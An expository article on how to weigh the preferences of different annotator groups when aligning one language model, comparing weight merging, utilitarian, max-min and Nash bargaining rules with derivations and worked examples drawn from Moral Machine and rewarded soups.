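# Averaging, max-min and Nash bargaining: how to combine the preferences of several groups in one aligned model

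## Annotator groups, reward models and the rules for combining preferences

Developers align a language model with human preferences by asking people to compare its responses and then training it to produce more of the kind they preferred. But people disagree, often along group lines such as country, age or political outlook. A developer who releases one model to everybody has to decide how much each group's judgements count. Here, an annotator group is a set of people whose judgements the developer treats as coming from one shared reward function, a formula that scores responses.

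One method that takes little compute is to train a model for each group and average the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a network behaves. Researchers usually describe the result as a utilitarian compromise, meaning it aims for the highest average satisfaction. Other methods maximise the satisfaction of the worst-off group, maximise the product of the groups' gains, or give badly served groups more influence during training. Economists and philosophers studied most of these rules long before language models existed. Their results apply to language models once the developer has a number for how much each group likes each response, which preference training supplies.

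### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the canonical recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022. The developer first teaches a raw text-predicting model to answer questions, which produces the reference model, π_ref. A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution, where π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. Preference training then takes three steps.

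It begins with comparisons. The reference model generates two responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one.

Next, the developer fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

The probability of choosing one response over the other depends only on the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance when the gap is 1 and a 95% chance when it is 3. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A reward model fitted only to the comparisons of group i gives the group reward r_i(x, y).

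In the last step the developer trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as the policy shifts probability towards responses the reference model rarely gives. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

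This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives a short derivation of the formula. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each response shows that log(π/π_ref) equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) works out a Bayesian reading of the formula, in which the reference model is the prior and exp(r/β) plays the role of the evidence.

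Lowering β shifts the trained policy towards higher-reward responses. Suppose the reference model gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, and B's reward is one unit higher. The trained policy gives B 23% of the time with β = 1, 86% of the time with β = 0.25, and almost always with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model could produce. Practical algorithms such as PPO only approximate this optimum, so arguments based on the formula describe ideal training. Lambert reports that most innovation in this area now concerns rewards that a program can check, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. Training on such rewards uses the same objective with a different source of reward.

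Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the closed-form optimum for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The Z term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses the difference between two rewards. The formula then expresses the annotators' choices through the policy alone, so the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons. A DPO model trained on one group's comparisons therefore still contains a reward for that group, which anyone with the trained and reference models can compute as β log(π/π_ref).

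### Weight merging

Weight merging averages the parameters of the group models to form one model: θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ, where the merge coefficients λ_i are shares that sum to one. Once the group models exist, changing the shares requires no further training. The average is usable only if models with parameters between those of the group models also perform well. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), the most important condition for this is that the group models start from the same pre-trained model. Models with a shared start end up with closer parameters, which tightens the survey's bound on the merging error. Networks with different starts may store the same feature in different neurons, and *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that merging them requires aligning the neurons first.

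In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), averaging the weights of language models that had each been trained from scratch produced models that scored close to random on benchmarks. Averages of models that had continued training from one common base slightly outperformed an ensemble, which runs all the models and combines their outputs. However, a common starting point does not guarantee that averaging will work. In *Model soups* (2022), an influential early study of averaging fine-tuned models, a high learning rate moved some models far from their starting point, and the selection procedure often rejected them. Averaging weights is also different from averaging behaviour, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so what a merged model maximises must be derived separately.

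### Sum, minimum and product

R_i(π) is the average reward that group i gets from policy π. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy raises one group's average reward without lowering another's. There are usually many such policies, and the rules differ in which one they select.

The utilitarian rule selects the policy with the highest sum R₁ + … + Rₙ, or equivalently the highest average. A weighted sum, μ₁R₁ + … + μₙRₙ, lets some groups count for more. A developer can mix two policies at random, so the achievable combinations of rewards form a convex set, and every Pareto-optimal point of a convex set maximises some weighted sum. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies compromise between agents who cannot communicate, uses the same fact to recover weights from a chosen compromise. The weights in the sum that a Pareto-optimal model maximises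 are its implied welfare weights, whatever method produced the model, and they need not equal the merge coefficients.

The max-min, or egalitarian, rule selects the policy with the highest value of min(R₁, …, Rₙ). It can miss an improvement, because two policies may tie on this minimum even though one is better for another group. Leximin avoids this by breaking such ties on the second worst-off group, then the third, and so on.

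The Nash bargaining rule needs one more ingredient, a disagreement point d = (d₁, …, dₙ), the reward each group gets if no agreement is reached. In language-model work this is often the reward from the reference model. Among the policies that leave no group below its d_i, the rule selects the one with the highest product

(R₁ − d₁) × … × (Rₙ − dₙ)

A group whose gain is close to zero pulls the whole product towards zero, so the rule avoids leaving anyone with almost nothing.

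One family contains all three. Let u_i = R_i − d_i be group i's gain, and let every gain be positive. The power mean is

M_p = ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the power mean M_p is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies as the Nash product does, and as p goes to −∞ it becomes the minimum. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) uses this family to work out which voting rules serve which idea of welfare. Differentiating M_p shows that, at the optimum, group i's implied welfare weight is proportional to u_i^(p−1). A group that has gained twice as much as another therefore gets the same weight as the other group under the utilitarian rule, half as much under the Nash rule and a quarter as much at p = −1. Its relative weight falls to zero in the max-min limit.

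### Harsanyi's case for the sum, Rawls's for the worst-off

The best-known defence of the sum comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). If a social ranking obeys the usual rationality conditions for choices under risk, and ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every individual does, then it must follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Treutlein points out that the theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argues for equal weights on the grounds that an impartial judge chooses as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, which makes the judge's expected utility the average utility. The online essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes this argument. Critics answer that these utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and that treating them as a measure of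 how well people fare requires a further argument.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also imagines people choosing without knowing who they will be, but denies that they may assume equal odds. They choose once, for life, some outcomes would be intolerable, and a decent guaranteed minimum matters more to them than anything they might gain above it. Rawls argues that people in this position should choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. He meant this rule for the basic institutions of a society and measured positions by rights, opportunities and income. Critics usually object that the rule would sacrifice any amount of benefit to the many for a tiny gain to the worst-off. For a language model, the argument seems strongest where a badly served group gets degrading or dangerous answers and weakest where it gets a tone it dislikes.

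### Nash's axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect from a chance to cooperate. The answer rests on four conditions, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists as axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the solution leaves no improvement that would help one party without hurting another.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same.
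- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options that nobody selected disappear, the solution stays where it was.

Only the Nash product satisfies all four. To prove this, we rescale the utilities so that disagreement lies at (0, 0) and the point with the highest product at (1, 1). No available bargain can then lie above the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, because mixing such a bargain with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. We can therefore enlarge the set of bargains to a symmetric region on or below that line. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make (1, 1) the only solution in this region, and by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is also the solution for the original set.

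In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. In the solution, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill had kept his ball, the gains would have been 14 and 4, with a higher total but a lower product of 56.

Dropping the symmetry axiom allows weighted versions, in which each party's gain is raised to an exponent that represents its bargaining power. A developer could give larger groups more influence by assigning them larger exponents. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes an alternative that drops independence of irrelevant alternatives and selects the Pareto-optimal point where each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had.

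### Comparing rewards between groups

Scale invariance matters because nobody knows how to compare one group's reward units with another's. Preference data don't fix the zero point. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount f(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. The size of a reward gap is also ambiguous. If one group prefers the polite answer 95% of the time and another group 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula assigns them reward gaps of about 2.9 and 0.4. The first group may care more, or its members may just agree more with one another or have read the answers more carefully.

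An example from Kıbrıs shows that putting a group's payoffs on a larger scale can help it under the sum, hurt it under max-min and make no difference under the Nash rule. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get zero without a deal. The Nash and max-min rules both select t = 1/2, while the sum is the same at every tariff. Doubling the Union's payoffs doesn't change its preferences, and the Nash rule still selects 1/2. But the max-min rule now selects 2/3, which is worse for the Union. The sum becomes 2 − t, which is highest at t = 0, so the Union gets everything.

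Summing the groups' rewards therefore requires a common unit but not a common zero, because adding a constant to one group's reward changes every policy's total by the same amount. Taking the minimum of raw rewards requires both a common unit and a common zero. Measuring each group's gain from a disagreement point provides a common zero but not a common unit.

Some authors still think that utility can be compared between people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons on commonsense, conceptual and practical grounds and suggests using the smallest perceivable increment of happiness as an aid. Alignment research usually assumes a common scale. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) takes average utility as its goal, citing Harsanyi. Its model sets the same zero for every user by including an option worth nothing to anyone,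 and fixes the unit by assuming random noise of the same size for every user.

Rescaling each group's rewards to equal variance also gives them a common unit, but it does not protect the group that loses. In a two-player example from Treutlein, maximising the sum of variance-normalised utilities gives one player −1 and the other 3, although both could have had 0 without compromising.

The Nash product does not need the groups' rewards to be on a common scale, but for the same reason it does not reflect real differences in stakes. If one group has ten times as much to lose, multiplying its rewards by ten to reflect this leaves the selected policy unchanged. The rule also depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose two groups divide a total reward of 1. If the disagreement point is zero for both, each gets half. If it is instead set by a reference model that gives one group 0.5 and the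 other nothing, the Nash rule selects 0.75 and 0.25, so the first group keeps its advantage of 0.5.

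## Moral Machine: averaging voters' preference vectors

The earliest clear case of averaging parameters to represent people comes from research on self-driving cars. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used data from Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked them to choose between two outcomes, each of which killed a different group of characters. About 1.3 million people made 18 million choices, in sessions of 13. The researchers fitted a preference vector to each person and averaged the vectors into a single rule that a car could apply in a split second.

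### How a preference vector ranks two outcomes

A list x of 23 numbers describes each outcome. The numbers record whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 types (pregnant woman, male athlete, dog and so on) and in total. A voter's preference vector β holds one weight for each number. An outcome's score is the dot product β·x, which multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The outcome with the higher score ranks first.

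As a simplified example, suppose a voter's vector gives 0.4 for each person spared, an extra 0.3 for each child, and 0.5 if the people spared were crossing legally. Sparing three adult passengers scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Sparing an adult and a child who were crossing legally scores 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.6, so the voter prefers to spare the pedestrians.

People do not answer with perfect consistency, so the model predicts a probability:

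P(voter prefers x to z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, used here in place of the Bradley–Terry formula's logistic curve. A gap of 0.4 gives a 66% chance. The researchers fitted β to each voter's answers the way a developer fits a reward model.

### What the average maximises

The researchers averaged the voters' preference vectors with equal weights, β̄ = (β₁ + … + β_N)/N. Because scores are linear in β, any outcome's score under β̄ equals the average of the voters' scores for it. A car that follows β̄ therefore applies the utilitarian rule, with each voter's score as their utility, and the merge coefficients equal the implied welfare weights.

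Noothigattu and colleagues first wanted a model whose predicted rankings matched the mixture of all the voters' rankings. They found no workable formula, so they matched utilities instead and proved that the average vector gives the closest fit in KL divergence. They then treated each decision as an election with ballots drawn from the averaged model. Any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, will accept the option with the highest average score. The choice of voting rule therefore hardly matters once the vectors have been combined, because averaging has already set each voter's weight.

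The researchers tested the averaging by comparing its choices in 3,000 cases with those of a Borda count, in which each voter awards points to options by rank. The two methods agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. But a Borda count over two options is a majority vote, so this test could not show whether the same minority kept losing. Each voter's vector was also a rough estimate, since the average voter gave about 14 answers to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with ten features, the researchers recovered the right winner 84% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92% with 100. They expected much of the noise to cancel out in the average.

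### A minority wins less than its share of disputes

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how averaging affects a minority. Its model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. Each person can answer unlimited questions, which amounts to reporting a preference vector directly. All vectors have length one, so nobody gains influence by reporting a longer one. Without this restriction, a voter who answers more consistently would get a longer fitted vector and so count for more in a plain average.

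When voters report their preferences truthfully, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed decisions than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups become more opposed.

To see why, suppose the preference vectors lie in a plane, the majority is 70% of the population and the minority 30%, and the difference x − z between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction. Two preference vectors rank x and z differently when their dot products with x − z have opposite signs. For vectors φ degrees apart, this happens in φ/180 of all choices.

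For groups 90° apart, the calculation runs as follows:

- The majority's vector is (1, 0) and the minority's is (0, 1), so the average is (0.7, 0.3).
- The average lies arctan(0.3/0.7) = 23.2° from the majority's vector and 66.8° from the minority's.
- The groups disagree in 90/180 = 50% of choices.
- The average disagrees with the majority in 23.2/180 = 12.9% of choices. Since it lies between the two vectors, it sides with the minority in all of these.
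- The minority therefore wins 12.9/50 = 25.8% of disputes.

At any other angle φ between the two groups' vectors, the average lies α degrees from the majority's vector, where tan α = 0.3 sin φ / (0.7 + 0.3 cos φ). The minority then wins α/φ of the disputes.

| Angle between the groups | Angle from the majority's vector to the average | Disputes the minority wins | All choices that match the minority's preference |
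|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 17.0° | 28% | 76% |
| 90° | 23.2° | 26% | 63% |
| 120° | 25.3° | 21% | 47% |
| 150° | 18.8° | 13% | 27% |
| 180° | 0° | 0% | 0% |

The share stays below 30% at every angle. The components of the two groups' vectors perpendicular to the average must cancel, so 0.7 sin α = 0.3 sin(φ − α), and the ratio of sin α to sin(φ − α) is 3 to 7. Because sin x / x falls as x grows, the ratio of α to φ − α is smaller than 3 to 7, so α is less than 30% of φ.

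The average sides with the minority only when the minority's stake, measured by its score gap, is more than 7/3 times the majority's. This almost never happens when the groups are nearly opposite, because every dispute then matters about equally to both.

### Fewer disputes won, but not always a worse outcome

The minority can win less than 30% of disputes without being worse off than under a proportional method such as randomised dictatorship, which follows the vector of a person drawn at random. If a new person is drawn for each decision, the minority wins 30% of disputes on average.

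We can compare averaging with randomised dictatorship by how much each group's average score improves on a coin toss, as a fraction of the improvement the group would get by deciding everything itself. If the choices are randomly oriented, this fraction is the cosine of the angle between the group's vector and the vector used to decide. For groups whose vectors are 90° apart, randomised dictatorship gives the majority 0.70 and the minority 0.30, while averaging gives them 0.92 and 0.39. Both groups do better under averaging because the minority wins the disputes that matter most to it and gives way on the others.

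This holds until the groups are about 115° apart. Beyond that, both methods leave the minority worse off than a coin toss would, and the minority does worse under averaging. At 120°, it gets −0.08 under averaging and −0.05 under randomised dictatorship. The comparison assumes that vectors of equal length represent equal stakes, which preference data cannot establish.

### Strategic reporting

The analysis so far assumes that both groups report their true preferences. Feffer and colleagues also analysed a game in which each group reports whatever vector brings the average closest to its true preferences. Whenever this game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, a pair of reports that neither group would want to change on its own, the majority wins every dispute.

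In the 90° example, the majority reports (0.904, −0.429) instead of (1, 0), exaggerating its opposition to what the minority wants. If the minority truthfully reports (0, 1), the average is (0.633, 0), which points exactly along the majority's true vector, and the minority's share of disputes falls from 26% to zero. The minority has no better reply, because no vector of length one has a second coordinate above 1, so no report can raise the average's second coordinate above zero.

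An equilibrium exists only if the majority is enough larger than the minority and their true vectors are close enough. With a 70/30 split, the same geometry limits the angle between the true vectors to about 155°. At larger angles, the minority can always move the average to the other side of the majority's vector, the majority then adjusts its report, and the reports never settle.

Feffer (2023) argues in a plain-language summary of the work that these results do not require members of a group to collude, because a rational individual would choose the same report alone. That assumption seems doubtful for Moral Machine, where one respondent moves the average by less than a millionth and has little reason to work out the best lie. Misreporting is a greater danger where a few organised groups each supply a vector.

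### Other ways to combine the vectors

A median is the usual defence against exaggerated reports, but it has no single definition in more than one dimension. Feffer reports that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, can be manipulated. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each weight separately, resists lies by individuals but not by coordinated groups. In the 70/30 example, both medians equal the majority's vector because more than half the voters hold it, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is truthful.

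Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied labellers' incentive to lie about their preferences when reward models are linear. They proved that if none of k labellers can gain by lying, average welfare can in the worst case be as low as 1/k of the best achievable. Their own method combines a coordinate-wise median of the labellers' parameters with cautious reward estimates. Under extra assumptions about the data and the available policies, it leaves labellers only a small incentive to lie.

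Randomised dictatorship removes the incentive to lie and gives each group its proportional share. Feffer notes that people may still object to letting a randomly chosen stranger decide for them.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer et al., 2026) proposes the angular mean, the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors. For two groups with 70% and 30% of the voters, whose vectors are an angle φ apart, it minimises 0.7α² + 0.3(φ − α)², where α is its angle from the majority's vector. This gives α = 0.3φ, so the minority wins exactly 30% of disputes at every φ below 180°. Total welfare is lower than under plain averaging, by about 0.2% at 90° and 10% at 150°.

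Baharav and colleagues proved that, for any number of groups, the angular mean agrees with each group on at least that group's population share of all comparisons, provided the items are randomly oriented. This standard is easier to meet than a proportional share of disputes, because it also counts comparisons on which everyone agrees. In the 70/30 example, the plain average meets it as long as the groups are less than about 146° apart.

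How much the choice between the plain and angular means matters depends on how far people disagree. Among 137 Moral Machine respondents, Baharav and colleagues found that two people's vectors were only 21° apart on average and never more than 54° apart. The plain and angular means differed by 0.03°, so averaging did little harm to minorities in that sample. They then kept only the two features that made disagreement vary most, which raised the average angle to 80°. With those features, the plain mean gave the worst-served respondent 0.4 times a proportional share of agreement, while the angular mean gave 1.9 times.

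A developer can also keep the groups' models separate and let them vote on each decision. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, trained a model on each country's Moral Machine answers and combined the models' votes with rules that give like-minded voters a proportional share of decisions over time. When the countries disagreed, these rules distributed satisfaction more equally than one model trained on all countries' answers did. However, the rules consider decisions together or keep track of earlier ones, so a fixed preference vector cannot implement them.

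### From preference vectors to network weights

The link between averaging and the utilitarian rule also holds for reward models that are linear in shared features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies such models, in which the reward is the dot product of a parameter vector and a list of features. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) takes the features from a language model's embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent text, and assumes that they are rich enough to make each person's preferences linear. Under that assumption, a weighted average of the parameters represents the weighted sum of the utilities, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) explains. The features can be complicated functions of the text, as long as every group's reward model uses the same ones.

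Fine-tuning a whole network usually breaks this condition, because it changes the features as well as the weights placed on them. Averaging two networks' parameters therefore may not produce a network that maximises the average of their groups' rewards. The angle between the networks' parameters also does not measure how much the groups disagree, because two networks can behave alike with quite different parameters.

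The size of the averaged reward also matters for a language model, though it did not for the car, which chose the option with the higher score. If the two groups have exactly opposite rewards, r and −r, the 70/30 average is 0.4r. The car would follow the majority in every case, as if the minority did not exist. A language model trained on 0.4r with a KL penalty would still move towards the majority's preferred responses, but the log-odds between any two responses would change only 40% as much as they would if the model were trained on the majority's reward alone.

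## Rewarded soups: what a weight-averaged model maximises

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced weight merging as a low-compute way to serve people who want different things from a language model. It takes only one training run per reward, whereas the usual alternative, training on a weighted mixture of rewards μ₁r₁ + … + μₙrₙ, takes a new run for every set of weights.

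The merge coefficients do not necessarily act as welfare weights, so an equal merge may not count every group equally. Whether it does depends on how the developer trained the group models and on how their rewards change with the parameters.

### The recipe and its two hypotheses

The developer starts from one instruction-following model and trains n copies of it, each with reinforcement learning on a different reward. They then merge the copies using a range of coefficients, test each merged model on validation prompts and keep the one that scores best on whatever reward the user cares about.

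Rame and colleagues designed rewarded soups for personalisation. They argued that no single model can suit everyone and that users should be able to have their own coefficients. A single public model needs one fixed set of coefficients.

The method rests on two working hypotheses, which the researchers tested on many tasks but proved only approximately and in simplified settings. Let R_k(θ) be the average value of reward k for the model with parameters θ. The first hypothesis is linear mode connectivity:

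R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λₙR_k(θₙ) for every reward k

A developer could obtain the right-hand side by drawing one of the n models at random for each prompt. The hypothesis is therefore that merging does at least as well as this lottery on every reward. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* uses a weaker definition, in which the loss along the line between two models must not rise noticeably above the worse model's loss. For an annotator group, the worse model is normally the one trained for the other group, so the weaker property gives the group little protection.

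The second hypothesis is that the merged models cover the Pareto front, meaning every Pareto-optimal combination of rewards that the same training procedure could reach. If this holds, then for any weighted sum of the rewards, some merged model maximises it. But the hypothesis does not specify which merge coefficients correspond to which weights.

### Two training runs against many

In the main language experiments, the researchers trained Meta's LLaMA-7B to summarise Reuters news stories and Reddit posts. One reward model scored the summaries for completeness and the other for faithfulness to the source. The researchers trained one model on each reward, merged the two models in varying proportions, and compared the results with models trained directly on mixtures of the rewards.

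The two families are compared by hypervolume, here the area between a family's front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On the news stories, merging scored 0.367 and mixed-reward training 0.340. On the Reddit posts, merging was slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186. Merging therefore came within 8% of mixed-reward training or better, using two training runs instead of a separate run for every weighting.

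These numbers compare whole fronts, so they can't be used to tell whether an equal merge gives the same trade-off as training on an equal mixture. More direct evidence comes from an image-captioning experiment with two word-overlap metrics, where setting the merge coefficients to the desired weights gave close to the best result.

Most of the rewards also measured qualities that the same person might want together. In one test, all four reward models measured whether an assistant's answer was adequate. Combining rewards is harder when groups of people want opposite answers.

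### With quadratic rewards, steeper groups count for less

Near its peak, a smooth reward looks like an upside-down bowl. Suppose that group i's average reward is

R_i(θ) = c_i − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖²

where θ_i is the group's own model, c_i is the reward it gets from that model, and ‖θ − θ_i‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters. The number η_i is the steepness, which determines how fast the reward falls as the model moves away from θ_i.

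To find the model that maximises the weighted sum μ₁R₁ + … + μₙRₙ, we set its gradient to zero:

μ₁η₁(θ − θ₁) + … + μₙηₙ(θ − θₙ) = 0

Solving for θ gives

θ = (μ₁η₁θ₁ + … + μₙηₙθₙ) / (μ₁η₁ + … + μₙηₙ)

This is a merge of the group models with each λ_i proportional to μ_iη_i. Rame and colleagues proved the result to show that some merge is optimal for any choice of weights. Read in the other direction, it gives the implied welfare weights of a merge:

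μ_i is proportional to λ_i/η_i

An equal merge therefore weights each group by 1/η_i. If one group's reward falls four times as steeply as another's, that group gets a quarter of the other's weight. To maximise the plain sum, the developer would have to make each group's coefficient proportional to how steeply its reward falls.

This is because each group model maximises its group's reward, however much the group would lose by moving away from that maximum. Multiplying a group's reward by four quadruples that loss but leaves the maximum in the same place, so the merge doesn't change. An equal merge minimises the total squared distance to the group models, which treats the same distance as an equal loss for every group.

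### A worked example with two groups

For example, a model might have two parameters, with group A's reward peaking at (0, 0) with steepness 1 and group B's at (1, 0) with steepness 4. Both c_i are zero, so each group's loss is minus its reward. The Pareto-optimal models are the points (t, 0) between the two peaks, where t is B's merge coefficient. There, A's loss is t² and B's is 4(1 − t)².

The Nash rule's disagreement point comes from the reference model, for which the table shows two possible positions.

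| Rule | B's coefficient | A's loss | B's loss | Total loss | Implied weights, A : B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 4 : 1 |
| Utilitarian | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1 : 1 |
| Max-min | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 2 : 1 |
| Nash, reference model at (0.5, −1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 4 : 1 |
| Nash, reference model at (0.2, −1) | 0.405 | 0.16 | 1.42 | 1.58 | 5.9 : 1 |

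B fares worse under the equal merge, with a loss of 1.00. The utilitarian optimum would reduce B's loss to 0.16 while increasing A's by 0.39. The max-min rule also moves the model towards B, until the two losses are equal.

With the reference model at (0.5, −1), A starts with a reward of −1.25 and B with −5. Their gains from agreement are 1.25 − t² and 5 − 4(1 − t)², and the product of these gains is highest at t = 0.5, which is the equal merge. With the reference model at (0.2, −1), the starting rewards are −1.04 and −6.56, and the product is highest near t = 0.405. A now starts closer to its peak, and the Nash rule preserves part of that advantage.

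The match between the equal merge and the Nash rule is not specific to these numbers. Group i's gain over the reference model is

η_i(‖θ_ref − θ_i‖² − ‖θ − θ_i‖²)

The Nash rule is scale-invariant, so the factor η_i does not affect its choice. If the reference model is equally far from the two peaks, the problem is symmetric and the Nash rule selects the midpoint, even if one reward is steeper than the other. Under these assumptions, the equal merge is a Nash bargain, but it is also the utilitarian optimum only if the two rewards are equally steep.

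Whether B has a fair complaint depends on what its steepness represents. If B's reward model only uses a larger scale, we can divide its rewards by four. Both groups then have steepness 1, and the equal merge is also the utilitarian and max-min choice. If B really has four times as much at stake, the equal merge doesn't account for this. Every point on the line corresponds to some coefficient, so a developer could also keep the merging method and choose the coefficients by max-min or Nash bargaining.

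### With a shared KL penalty, merging can be exactly utilitarian

Developers normally train with a KL penalty, which stops each group's model before it reaches the peak of its reward. How far the model moves then depends on how strong the reward is, and this changes the result.

Take a log-linear policy, in which the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)). Here φ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and response, and the dot product θ·φ is the response's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Because the logits are linear in θ, averaging the parameters averages the logits. In terms of probabilities, the merged policy is a weighted product of the group policies:

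π_merged ∝ π₁^λ₁ × … × πₙ^λₙ

Suppose that each group policy is the exact optimum of KL-regularised training, so that π_i ∝ π_ref · exp(r_i/β). Since the coefficients sum to one, substituting gives

π_merged ∝ π_ref · exp((λ₁r₁ + … + λₙrₙ)/β)

Training on the mixed reward λ₁r₁ + … + λₙrₙ would give the same policy. The implied welfare weights now equal the merge coefficients, so merging with equal coefficients maximises the average reward minus the usual KL penalty.

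Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) derived the same product formula in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. They used it to build a method that runs the separate models side by side and averages their logits for each next token. This uses more memory than a merged model because all the models have to be loaded at once.

Suppose one group prefers a polite answer to a blunt one 95% of the time, while another prefers the blunt one 60% of the time. Their reward gaps are 2.94 in favour of the polite answer and 0.41 in favour of the blunt one. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and β = 1, the group models give the polite answer 95% and 40% of the time. The equal merge has a gap of (2.94 − 0.41)/2 = 1.27, so it gives the polite answer 78% of the time. Picking one of the two models at random would give the polite answer 67.5% of the time, so merging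 gives the more united group more influence.

A rearrangement shows how this result relates to the quadratic one. Substituting the formula for π_i into the training objective gives

E[r_i] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = constant − β · KL(π ‖ π_i)

Group i's penalised reward thus falls from its peak by β times the KL divergence from group i's own model. This has the same form as the quadratic reward, with KL divergence in place of squared distance and β in place of η_i. The merge is utilitarian because β is the same for every group, so their rewards fall equally steeply.

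If the developer uses a different penalty for each group, the implied welfare weight becomes λ_i/β_i. Halving the penalty for one group's model doubles that group's welfare weight. A developer could change these weights accidentally by tuning β separately to get the best model for each group.

### Steepness that depends on direction

Both derivations simplify how a network responds to a change in its parameters. The quadratic one assumes that each reward falls equally fast in every direction from its maximum, but one group may care most about changes in tone and another about changes in factual detail.

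Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrated the problem with two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The rewards r₁ and r₂ peak at (1, 1) and (3, −1). They are equally steep along x, but r₂ is four times as steep along y. An equal merge gives (2, 0), but the sum of the rewards is highest at (2, −0.6). No choice of merging coefficients can produce this point, because every merge lies on the line between the two peaks.

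The equal merge is also worse for both groups than another available point. Their losses are 2 and 5 at the merge, (2, 0), but 1.95 and 4.15 at (1.6, −0.26). The merged model is therefore not Pareto-optimal. It does not maximise any weighted sum with positive weights, so it has no implied welfare weights.

For two rewards, Rame and colleagues bounded how far the best merged model can fall short of the optimum. The bound depends on M, the largest ratio between the rewards' steepness in any direction. If each group would lose the same amount by switching to the other group's model, then for the equally weighted average of the rewards the shortfall is at most 2.8% of that amount when M = 2 and 17% when M = 10.

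Xie and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models on mixtures of the rewards before merging them. In their example, they train one model on 60% of r₁ and 40% of r₂, and the other on the reverse. Merging the two equally gives a model at about (2, −0.58), very close to the optimum for the sum of the rewards. For other target weights, the developer finds the merging coefficients by solving a small set of linear equations.

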